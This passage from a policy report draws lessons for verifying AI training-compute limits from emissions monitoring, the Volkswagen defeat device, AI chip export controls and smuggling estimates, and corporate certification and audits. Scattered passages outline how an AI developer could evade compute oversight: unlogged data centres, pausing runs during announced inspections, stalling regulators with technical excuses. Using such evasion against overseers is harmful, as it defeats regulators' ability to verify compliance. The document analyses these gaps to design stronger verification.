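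Some plants may have misled the regulator without tampering with their monitors. Many had monitors on only some of their boilers and could have shifted production to dirtier, unmonitored ones. Every published reading would still have been correct. Similarly, an AI developer could keep an exact log for one data centre and move its largest training run to an unlogged one.

Not every plant under pressure reported meeting the limit. Reported compliance in the key regions fell from 100% to around 50% when the limit changed, and by their own monitors' readings, nearly half the plants there still hadn't met it by June 2016. Karplus and colleagues concluded that manipulation was "far from universal" but may have increased where compliance was costly or difficult. Monitors of the same general kind seem to have given less reliable readings where the rules were hard to meet than where they were easy.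 Because American allowances were very cheap, the American record can't show how reliable the meters there would be under similar pressure.

### Cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen had to satisfy US regulators that its diesel cars met limits on nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. It also had to certify to customs that the cars it imported complied with environmental law. It did so for nearly 590,000 vehicles knowing the certification was false, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

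In 2006 Volkswagen started work on a diesel engine for the American market. Its engineers found that they could not meet the new emissions limit and still make a car that enough people would buy, so they wrote software to cheat the test. The test took place in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers and followed a pattern of speeds that regulators had published. When the software recognised the pattern, it turned the emissions controls fully on. On the road it cut them back, and the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

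Even perfectly accurate laboratory instruments could have failed to detect this, because they measured emissions during the test and Volkswagen controlled how the car behaved while it was being tested. In 2014, the company refined the software because engineers suspected that running in test mode was damaging parts of the exhaust system. Cars then started in road mode and switched to test mode only when they detected a test, partly by monitoring the angle of the steering wheel. Volkswagen installed the change in cars already on the road and told regulators and customers that it would improve durability and emissions.

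Outsiders found the discrepancy by testing cars on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions with portable equipment. The results, published in March 2014, showed that certain Volkswagens emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory. The two measurements should have roughly agreed, so the researchers could tell something was wrong without finding the software or obtaining the company's records.

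California's air regulator, working with the EPA, then tested the cars itself and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. For more than 18 months, Volkswagen employees answered with data and presentations that blamed innocent technical faults. The company was also charged with destroying documents.

Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies in March 2017 (Fortune, 2017). It paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. Two earlier settlements, covering the cars and the environmental damage, came to $14.7 billion and $1 billion. This brought the US total to about $20 billion, or roughly $34,000 for each affected car. Volkswagen also accepted three years of probation, an independent monitor and a requirement to test its cars with the kind of portable equipment that had revealed its cheating.

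A grand jury indicted six executives and employees. The FBI had arrested one of them in Miami days earlier, and the other five were believed to be in Germany. US courts later sentenced two Volkswagen employees to prison, one for 40 months and the other for seven years. These severe penalties came only after the company had sold the cars for years. If the managers thought discovery was very unlikely, even a huge penalty would have done little to deter them.

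### Who controls the measurement

A meter makes a company's report more reliable only if the company cannot influence the reading and someone compares it with an independent measurement. Volkswagen was able to influence its test results, and the road study provided the independent measurement. American power plants run their own monitors, so they also have some opportunity to cheat, but they face separate stack tests, EPA audits and air monitors that they don't control.

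AI developers usually control the software that would record their chip use, so their logs are closer to a company statement than to an independent meter. Metering built into the chips is one proposed remedy. A published inspection schedule would create the same weakness as the published driving pattern in the Volkswagen case, because a developer could pause a large training run and serve users while inspectors were present. Electricity readings from the utility would be harder to influence, and a regulator could compare them with the log, but they would not show what the chips were computing.

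Someone also has to be able to act on a mismatch. Volkswagen delayed regulators for a year and a half with plausible technical explanations. An AI developer could also offer many explanations, such as faulty sensors or inefficient code, and a delay that long would outlast many training runs.

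## Export controls: buyers' declarations and the trade in AI chips

Exported goods are harder to check than a power station's emissions, because they leave the country and may change hands again. A US company that exports a sensitive product has to establish who will use it and for what, mostly by taking the buyer's word. US export control therefore depends on what the buyer tells the exporter and what the exporter tells the government. These controls have covered advanced AI chips since October 2022, but large numbers appear to have reached China anyway.

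### What the exporter has to establish

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of goods that have both civilian and military uses. An exporter first classifies its product against the government's control list. It can ask for an official ruling if it is unsure, but BIS's *FY 2023 Annual Report* gives an average response time of 201 days, so companies have a good reason to classify products themselves. The classification, destination, buyer and intended use determine whether the exporter needs a licence.

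The exporter then screens the buyer against government lists. The Entity List names foreign parties that generally cannot receive goods BIS controls without a licence. The Unverified List names parties whose legitimacy BIS has been unable to confirm. The exporter also collects a declaration of the end user and end use. Even for goods that need no licence, a party on the Unverified List must sign a statement promising to follow the rules and accept an inspection.

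Officials review few exports in advance. In the 2023 fiscal year, companies shipped $8.5 billion of goods under a BIS licence, or 0.4% of US exports, and another 0.9% under exceptions to the licensing rules. Exporters decided for themselves that most of the rest didn't need a licence. That decision is harder for chips than for goods such as office furniture. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that BIS required no meaningful outside review of chip companies' export control programmes.

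An exporter that unknowingly passes on a buyer's lie is not guilty of false certification unless it should have known the statement was false. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it certified computing that a contractor did for it.

### Visits to the buyer

BIS tests some declarations through end-use checks, in which an official visits the foreign buyer to find the goods and see how the buyer is using them. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* counts 1,840 of these checks in 73 countries, all but 54 of them after the goods had shipped. The previous year's total was just over 1,440.

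Very few people do this work. In mid-2025, BIS had 12 export control officers abroad, based in ten cities (BIS 2025). By July 2026 it had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65, according to its head's testimony to Congress (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). The 2025 and 2026 figures may not count exactly the same jobs.

Checks in China are especially rare. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 174 post-shipment checks for China and Hong Kong in the 2024 fiscal year, against about 1.79 million exports, or roughly one check per 10,000. This ratio makes coverage look worse than it is, because many of those exports are goods that nobody would want to inspect.

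The same audit found that 99 of the 642 checks BIS had approved for China and Hong Kong over five years were still open in its system. Officials had never carried out 23 of these, and they had left the other 76 without a final decision, half of them for more than a year. BIS's managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. In 13 cases, staff had failed to add a Chinese party to the watch list after an unsatisfactory check, so its next licence application might have escaped extra scrutiny.

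BIS also needs the host government's consent to carry out a check. China had allowed no checks for more than two years when, in October 2022, BIS announced that it could move a company from the Unverified List to the much stricter Entity List if a check had not taken place within 60 days. Over the next year it completed more than 130 checks in China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). Access improved once refusal could lead to tighter restrictions, which would matter to any compute regulator that had to inspect data centres abroad.

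### Why the results don't give a rate of false declarations

BIS rates a check favourable if the buyer is complying, unfavourable if there are signs of a violation, and unverified if the officer could not complete it, for example because the company was not at its address. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) reports that of 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, 38 (6%) were unfavourable and 94 (14%) were unverified. Even if every favourable rating was right, the share with a problem could be from 6% to 20%, depending on how many of the unverified buyers were hiding a violation.

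The State Department runs a separate programme for weapons exports, and its results look worse. Just under a third of the cases it closed in the 2025 fiscal year were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. Both programmes choose targets that look risky, but they choose them differently, so the difference in results doesn't mean that arms buyers lie more often than other buyers.

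Suppose that 10,000 out of a million shipments look risky, and that the declaration is false for 10% of those and 0.1% of the others. The overall rate of false declarations is then about 0.2%. An agency that checked only the risky-looking shipments would find a rate of 10%, about fifty times the overall rate, and would miss about half of the false declarations.

To correct for this, a statistician would need to know how likely BIS was to select each shipment, and BIS doesn't know. The auditors found that specialists searched millions of records by hand, each in their own way. One looked at transactions up to 12 months old and another went back five years. Most did not know or use the official targeting guidelines, and they kept no record of the analysis behind their choices. The share of unfavourable results in the Russia and Belarus checks rose from 1% in the first year to 7% in the second,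 which could reflect more diversion, better targeting or both. The auditors concluded that BIS had "no real ability to measure" how much the checks improved compliance.

BIS could better estimate how many declarations are false by adding a modest random sample to its targeted checks. If 300 randomly chosen checks found no violations, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of declarations were false, provided that its officers could recognise a false one. But random checks would catch fewer violators per visit, so an agency with a few dozen people abroad has a clear reason to send them where it expects violations.

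### How many AI chips reached China

The best estimates of chip diversion come from outside the government. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have provided about 10% of the training capacity that China acquired that year, but the estimates of that share ranged from 1% to 40%.

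*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, covers a longer period. Its median estimate through the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips), with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's total computing power and 3% of the world's.

Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It first added up the chips reported as diverted or missing in indictments and news investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that number to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sold in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for chips that bypassed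 these sellers. This gave about 700,000.

The first method depends heavily on the share of smuggled chips that become known. Epoch AI assumed a median of 25%, partly by analogy with research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. Before any discount for false allegations, 300,000 known chips would mean a total of 375,000 if the share were 80% and 3 million if it were 10%. Two unproved allegations account for nearly nine tenths of the known chips, so Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that as few as half of the chips in one case, and none in the other, had reached China.

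The second method has a similar weakness, since reporters can count only the sellers they find. Some cases are also used in both calculations, so the two results are not fully independent. Other estimates broadly agree, but this adds limited support because they share a source. The newsletter ChinaTalk built on the CNAS model to reach its estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and Epoch AI did the same for the black-market half of its estimate.

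Trade statistics provide a separate check on buyers' declarations. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Countries' trade figures often disagree for ordinary reasons, such as treating goods in transit differently, but this gap is large, and people had a strong reason to hide these shipments. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, examined six months of government records and concluded that its findings "almost certainly understate" the number of diverted chips.

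Smuggling seems to have grown as the rules tightened. In April 2025 the US began requiring licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China under the earlier rules. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers then moved more than $1 billion of AI chips in about three months. The rules loosened in January 2026, when BIS began considering licences for more powerful chips, up to Nvidia's H200. This could allow exports of up to a million chips, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). If Chinese companies can buy good chips legally, they have less to gain from a false declaration.

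### Two criminal cases

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to export servers illegally to China. The US company Supermicro made the servers, and one of the accused was a co-founder who sat on its board. The recorded customer was a company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors allege that it bought $2.5 billion of servers, more than it could store or use, and that most of them went on to China, including $510 million worth in April and May 2025. BIS had put a hold on shipments to the customer long before the charges became public. The defendants face up to 20 years in prison if convicted, but the allegations have not yet been proved in court.

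The case against Hao Global was much smaller, but it led to a plea deal, so its figure is based on more than a prosecutor's accusation. The deal covers 1,776 H100s that are believed to have reached China, about 0.3% of the total if Epoch AI's median estimate is right. Criminal cases are good evidence that false declarations happen, and they sometimes show how large a single scheme was, but proven cases add up to a tiny part of the estimated trade.

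### Companies that report themselves

A company that discovers it has broken the rules has a financial reason to keep quiet if telling BIS would cost more than the expected penalty for silence. BIS has tried to change both amounts. According to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a law school blog, a rule BIS published in September 2024 made it quicker and simpler to disclose minor violations. The rule also confirmed that BIS would treat a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor, which raises the expected penalty.

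Matthew Axelrod, then head of enforcement at BIS, attributed a rise of nearly 80% in self-disclosures to the tougher treatment of companies that don't disclose violations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Enforcement, Compliance, Regulatory Efforts Reflect Expanded Role for BIS*. New and complicated controls may also have produced more violations to disclose. In a 2026 notice about paperwork, BIS estimated for planning purposes that 660 respondents would report violations, according to PolicyRisk. Even an actual count of disclosures would cover only the violations that companies noticed and chose to admit.

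Organizations that report their own export violations can avoid prosecution. In 2025 the Justice Department declined to prosecute the Universities Space Research Association after it disclosed violations. WilmerHale's *Voluntary Disclosure of Export Control Violations is Critical for Settling Criminal Liability* (2025) described the decision as an early sign that the Trump administration would keep rewarding cooperation. Leniency is less certain in civil cases. BIS fined Exyte, an engineering company, $1.5 million for failing to prevent transfers to companies on the Entity List. Troutman Pepper Locke, a law firm, presented that case as an example of the risks of self-disclosure, and warned that companies might deal with problems internally if the government punished those that came forward.

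BIS's largest recent settlement was with Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories. In February 2026 the company agreed to pay $252 million, the legal maximum, for illegally exporting equipment to a company on the Entity List. According to *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, by BIS's enforcement chief, Peters (2026), the maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. So the exports must have been worth about $126 million.

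Peters, who was asking for more power, told Congress that this maximum was too low to deter violations. A simple calculation supports this. If half the price of an illegal sale is profit and the seller's only risk is a fine of twice the sale price, the sale is worth making whenever the chance of a fine is below 25%. Prosecution, lost export rights and a damaged reputation make the real risk higher, especially for a large company.

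BIS's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Kessler contrasted this with earlier years, when, in his view, too many companies treated export controls as "a cost of doing business". The increase shows that enforcement became tougher, but not whether exporters became more truthful.

### Asking the chip where it is

A chip that could prove its location would make the buyer's declaration less important. In the simplest design, a server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip can be no further away than

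*d* = *c* × *t* / 2

where *c* is the speed of light and *t* the time for the round trip. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. A slow reply proves much less, because an ordinary network delay has the same effect as distance. A missing reply is also ambiguous, since the chip might be broken, switched off or somewhere it should not be. A regulator would need a rule for such silences, much like the Acid Rain Program's rule for missing readings.

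The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of location check on exported advanced chips. Another proposal, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would reward whistleblowers who report diversion. In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a set of export control bills, some of them on advanced chips, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026).

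Location checks would mainly help with chips that have not yet been sold. They also would not verify what a chip is used for, so a chip in the correct location could still be part of an undeclared training run.

### The hole in a compute inventory

The natural starting point for a compute inventory is the manufacturers' sales records. These are third-party reports, but unlike an employer reporting wages, a chip maker may have only its customer's word for where the chips will end up. If the customer's statement is false, the inventory lists the chips under the wrong company and country, and the developer that really has them can certify a total that omits them and still matches the official records.

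The other unproved allegation in Epoch AI's count shows how hard such a gap is to interpret. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at its sites. Comparing the two records revealed the gap but couldn't show whether the missing 50,000 chips had been diverted or were in storage, in transit or uncounted.

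Uncertainty about China's total compute makes the problem worse. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. An inspector who found 100,000 chips fewer than expected could not tell whether someone was hiding chips or the estimate was wrong.

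Smuggled chips are a more immediate threat to a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP on training runs than to one of 10²⁷. If an H100 has a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and achieves 40% of it, about 32,000 of them could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. That is about a twentieth of Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of smuggled chips. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time would need about half of the estimated total, working together. Reporters have mostly found orders of a few hundred to a few thousand chips, although the Supermicro case, if proved, involved far more.

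## Securities disclosure: accounts certified by chief executives

The chief executive and finance chief of a US public company certify its published accounts, and either can go to prison for knowingly signing a false certificate. An outside firm audits the accounts, and a public board inspects the auditors. Even so, among companies that later had to correct their accounts because of poor internal procedures, about two thirds had originally reported that those procedures were effective.

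### What the executives sign

Congress passed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* after large accounting frauds at Enron, an energy company, and WorldCom, a telecoms company. Section 302 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to sign a certificate with every annual and quarterly report. In it, they state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no important falsehood or omission, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances.

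The certificate also covers internal controls, the procedures that keep wrong figures out of the accounts, such as having a second person approve each payment. The executives state that they are responsible for these controls, have designed them so that important information from subsidiaries reaches the executives, and have recently evaluated how well the controls work. They must also tell the auditors about any serious flaws in the controls and any fraud by managers, however small.

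The part of the certification about controls makes it harder for an executive to plead ignorance. An executive who has never heard of a false invoice can truthfully say he knows of none. Likewise, an AI company's chief executive could truthfully say she knew of no training run above a compute cap if nobody had told her about one. If she also had to vouch for the system that counts the runs, she would have a reason to find out whether there were any.

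Section 404 adds a yearly report on the controls. Management assesses them and the outside auditor gives an opinion, as Accounting Today's *Material weaknesses in internal controls a decade after Sarbanes Oxley* explains. Congress later exempted smaller companies from needing the auditor's opinion.

Section 906 requires the same two executives to sign another certificate, this one with criminal penalties. It states that the report fully complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances. Under the U.S. Code's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* (2021), an executive who signs knowing that the report falls short faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the false certification is wilful, the maximum is 20 years and $5 million. Refusing to sign may not protect an executive from prosecution. In *Interpretation of Title IX of the Sarbanes-Oxley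 Act of 2002*, Biden (2003), then a senator, reported that the Justice Department believed it could also prosecute executives who filed no certificate.

The company chooses and pays its auditor, and the Act makes it illegal for executives to mislead that auditor. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Act created, inspects the largest audit firms every year and the others at least once every three years. The SEC oversees the PCAOB and pays rewards to whistleblowers.

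### What Arthur Andersen's collapse revealed

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen to estimate how much corporate fraud goes undetected. Andersen audited Enron and about a fifth of large US public companies. When the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to distrust the old accounts. Journalists and investors were also searching those companies for similar fraud.

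If Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, the extra fraud found among them suggests how much remained hidden elsewhere. The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. They counted only misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The companies did not know the extra scrutiny was coming, so it could not have deterred them.

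The calculation is a simple ratio:

*share detected in normal times* = *rate uncovered at other companies* / *rate uncovered at former Andersen clients*

One measure Dyck and colleagues used was restatements (formal corrections of published accounts), excluding those that corrected clerical errors. The published results imply that 51 of the 353 Andersen clients (14.4%) and 117 of the 2,404 others (4.9%) had misstatements that came to light in this period. Dividing the second rate by the first gives 0.34. For frauds exposed by auditors, the ratio was 0.29, though from only 21 cases. Pooling the two measures, they estimated that about a third of corporate fraud is detected, with a 95% range of 24% to 45%.

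In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4% of large companies were committing alleged securities fraud that was eventually caught. The researchers divided this by 0.33, the estimated share of fraud that gets caught, and estimated that about 10% of large companies were committing fraud, with a range of 7% to 14%. The same calculation for misstated accounts gives 41%, but the researchers cautioned that some of those errors may have been too small to matter.

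The 10% figure depends on a debatable choice of detection rate. Using only shareholder lawsuits over securities fraud, the researchers found a detection rate of 0.47, which would put the fraud rate at about 7%. They preferred the lower detection rate because securities fraud includes offences that have little to do with bookkeeping, such as hiding a price-fixing scheme from investors. A new auditor would be unlikely to uncover price fixing, so some of that fraud probably stayed hidden even at Andersen's clients. For the same reason, they regard their estimates of total fraud as minimums.

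The method would fail if Andersen's clients had been worse than other companies to begin with, but they were no worse on eight measures covering 1998 to 2000. The researchers also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny should have faded, and found similar restatement rates in the two groups. The ratio for shareholder lawsuits was 0.63, which could be due to chance but is too close to 0.47 to rule out a lasting difference between the groups. The evidence that most misstatements go undetected is therefore stronger than the evidence for the 10% fraud rate.

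An earlier draft, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014), estimated that a quarter of frauds were detected and that one large company in seven was committing fraud, so the estimates depend somewhat on the data and method. The lawsuits settled before any court had ruled on intent, so the study measures alleged fraud. Most of the misconduct began before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so the results show how much fraud existed under ordinary audits, without the Act's certificates.

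If only a third of false statements come to light, the penalty for being caught must be more than three times the gain from lying to deter it. A compute regulator could not easily estimate its own detection rate in the same way, because the method needs hundreds of companies and only a small number train the largest models. It could, however, replace a developer's auditor without warning, and the new auditor would have little reason to protect the old one's conclusions.

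### Companies that certified sound controls and then corrected their accounts

Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, tested the accuracy of companies' reports on their internal controls. They studied companies that had restated their accounts and whose errors they could link to a material weakness, a flaw in the controls serious enough to let an important error through. They then examined the control reports that these companies had filed with the original, incorrect accounts.

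Rice and Weber found that only 32.4% of the companies had reported a material weakness at the time. Most had reported that their controls were effective, and their auditors had not reported the weaknesses either. The share that reported a weakness fell over the period.

Every company in the sample had a weakness, so the two-thirds figure is not the share of all control reports that are false. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 companies have a material weakness and 16 of them admit it. The other 984 report effective controls, and 34 of those reports (about 3.5%) are wrong. An investor could trust a clean report most of the time, but would get no warning about two thirds of the companies with a problem. A regulator enforcing a compute cap would care most about the equivalent group, the companies that exceed the cap and fail to report it.

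A company might fail to report a weakness because it never found it or because it chose not to disclose it. Rice and Weber found that companies were less likely to report a weakness if they needed to raise money, were large, or paid their auditor more for non-audit work. They were more likely to report one if they were in poor financial health, their auditor had put in more effort, or they had recently changed auditors or managers. These patterns suggest that incentives mattered, but they can't show whether a particular executive knew of the weakness.

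*Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls* found some of the same patterns in the first year of reporting. It compared 56 companies that admitted weaknesses for 2004 only in an amended report with 344 that admitted them in their original report. The companies that amended their reports tended to be larger and to pay their auditors relatively more for non-audit services.

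Neither study covers weaknesses that nobody discovered. Rice and Weber also warned that their results may not apply to companies whose weaknesses never led to a restatement. Companies may admit to these other weaknesses even less often, since a weakness that let a large error through may have been easier to spot than most. But they might also be more candid about a weakness that had not yet distorted their accounts.

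Admitting a weakness can also make penalties more likely. In later research with Biyu Wu, Rice and Weber looked at 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010. Only 134 had reported material weaknesses before announcing the restatement, according to Global Compliance News' *Study disclosing internal control weaknesses may backfire* (2015). Those 134 were more likely to face penalties than the others, according to a summary by the American Accounting Association. The researchers reasoned that executives who had admitted a weakness could not plausibly claim later that they had been unaware of it.

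Companies that admitted weaknesses may have had worse problems, which could account for some of the difference. But if the explanation is right, the system gives executives a reason not to look closely for weaknesses. An AI developer could face the same difficulty if it told a regulator that its logs missed some of its chips. It would be more willing to say so if the regulator treated early admissions leniently.

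### Whether signing changed anything

On June 27, 2002, shortly before the Act became law, the SEC ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 688 large companies to certify their earnings figures by August 14. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, checked whether companies' share prices moved when they certified or, for those that had not, just after the deadline. They found no meaningful reaction in either case. Haslem's explanation, in a Florida State University article (2007), was that investors "had already sorted out which were good or bad".

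Another analysis of the same order, *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006), found instead that the shares of companies whose executives certified their accounts did better than expected on average. This suggests that the sworn statements somewhat reassured investors.

Share prices can't show whether the accounts became more accurate, so the disagreement is of limited importance here. Investors had seven weeks' notice of the deadline and could have expected most companies to certify. Executives might also have corrected their figures before signing, without changing the share price on the day they certified. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law on July 30, between the order and the deadline, so investors were reacting to several reforms at once.

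*Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that, under a voluntary system, companies that included a certificate were less likely to inflate their earnings. The most likely reason is that honest companies were more willing to sign. Once the law requires every company to sign, a signature no longer helps identify the honest ones.

None of this research isolates the effect of a compulsory signature on the accuracy of the accounts. The Act introduced certificates, new controls and the audit board at about the same time, so even a clear improvement after 2002 would be hard to attribute to the signature alone. An AI regulator could test whether signing helps by requiring it for some reports before others, though the results would be imprecise because there are so few large developers.

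### How often the auditors fall short

PCAOB inspectors check some of an accounting firm's audits for Part I.A deficiencies, which are cases where the auditor did not have enough evidence to support its opinion on a company's accounts or controls. The accounts may still be correct, so a deficiency rate of 20% doesn't mean that a fifth of the accounts were wrong.

The table shows the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency at the six largest US audit firms. The figures are from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026). The Big Four are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, and the companies they audit make up about 80% of the US stock market by value.

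| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The figures for BDO and Grant Thornton come from fewer than 31 audits a year each, so they are less precise than those for the Big Four. The PCAOB picks most of the audits it inspects because they look risky, as BIS does with its export checks, so the rates probably overstate how often auditors fall short across all audits.

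Smaller firms tend to do worse. The rate across all the firms the PCAOB inspected was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reported that inspectors found faults in 66% of the audits of brokerage firms they examined in 2025, down from more than 75% the year before.

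The Big Four's rate fell sharply in 2025. EY attributed its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The Center for Audit Quality, in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), described the falling rates as evidence of "meaningful progress". The center represents the audit industry, which benefits from that interpretation.

George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, doubted the Big Four's improvement in a CLS Blue Sky Blog article, *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). He put the odds that chance alone had produced it at about 1 in 14,000. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have fallen to between 14% and 17%. He suspected that the PCAOB or the SEC had removed some of the inspectors' findings. Audit firms have 30 days to challenge a draft report, and the SEC had recently replaced all but one of the PCAOB's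 board members.

Other changes make it plausible that oversight has weakened. The PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions against auditors in 2025, down from 51, and its fines halved to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). The Canadian Accountant reported that the PCAOB's budget had fallen by 9% and its staff by about 5%. Abroad, a survey of audit regulators found slightly more problems in 2025 than in 2024, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*.

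Kramer acknowledged that the suspicion was speculative, since the inspection process is confidential. Preliminary findings announced in 2025, before the new board members took office, had already pointed to an improvement at the largest firms. Better audits and more lenient inspections could both have contributed, and readers can't tell from the published rates how much each did. The same doubt would apply if a compute regulator reported fewer problems after a change of political leadership.

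### The case for making executives sign

Defenders of the Act argue that companies now restate their accounts less often. If so, the fall came after the Act's first few years. In Dyck and colleagues' data, the share of large companies misstating accounts that they later had to correct rose from 7% in 1998–1999 to 18% in 2002–2003, and stayed there in 2004–2005. The number of restatements also depends on how hard people look for errors, so neither this rise nor a later fall shows by itself whether accounts became more accurate.

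Defenders also argue that companies build better controls because an executive has to sign. This is plausible, since a chief executive who risks prison has good reason to ask where the numbers come from and to pay for a system that can trace them. Companies did report fewer material weaknesses over time, which is consistent with this argument. But Rice and Weber found that companies with weaknesses had also become less likely to report them, so they warned that the fall might not reflect better controls.

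A small reduction in fraud would justify the Act's cost. Dyck and colleagues estimated that complying costs about $3.8 million per company, or $19.9 billion a year in total. They also estimated that reducing the share of companies committing fraud from 10% to 9% would save shareholders about $25 billion a year, much of it by avoiding damage to companies' reputations. They did not test whether the Act had achieved this reduction.

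For AI developers, the duty to build and test controls looks more useful than the signature alone. To sign a similar certificate about training compute, a chief executive would need a compute inventory, a log for every cluster and someone responsible for reporting each large run. Auditors could test these before anyone broke the cap, for example by checking that chips chosen in a data centre appeared in the log. Such controls would catch a run that a subsidiary forgot to report. They would do less against executives who wanted to hide one, because the people who sign the certificate can also order staff to work around the controls.

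## Two audit experiments: factories in Gujarat and taxpayers in Denmark

Researchers who study audits usually have to rely on companies that volunteered for one or looked suspicious, which makes it hard to tell what the audit itself achieved. Two field experiments avoided this problem by selecting participants at random. In the Indian state of Gujarat, a lottery decided which factories would get a pollution auditor they had neither chosen nor paid. Auditors there had been hiding many violations, and changing how they were hired, paid and checked stopped most of this. In Denmark, the tax authority thoroughly audited more than 20,000 randomly chosen people. They had reported nearly all the income that an employer or bank also reported, but evaded tax on more than a third of the rest.

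### What a pollution audit bought in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Under the original system, the factory hired and paid an audit firm. The firm visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and sent its report to the factory and the state pollution board. As safeguards, auditors needed relevant degrees, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off an auditor who filed inaccurate reports.

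Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that nobody involved trusted the audit results. Factories paid about $480 for an audit on average, but taking and analysing all the required samples at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly $800. Auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as $200. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported. The board's officials thought the reports too inaccurate to use and gave them only a cursory review. Factory owners went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the board ignored them.

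The researchers checked the auditors' reports with back-checks, in which engineers from independent colleges visited the factories unannounced soon after the auditor and measured the same pollutants at the same places. For particles in chimney smoke, the auditors reported 7% of factories above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59%. The auditors placed 73% of factories in a narrow band just below the limit, while the engineers found 19% there. Across all pollutants, the auditors reported about 85% of readings as within the limit and the engineers 56%, so about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

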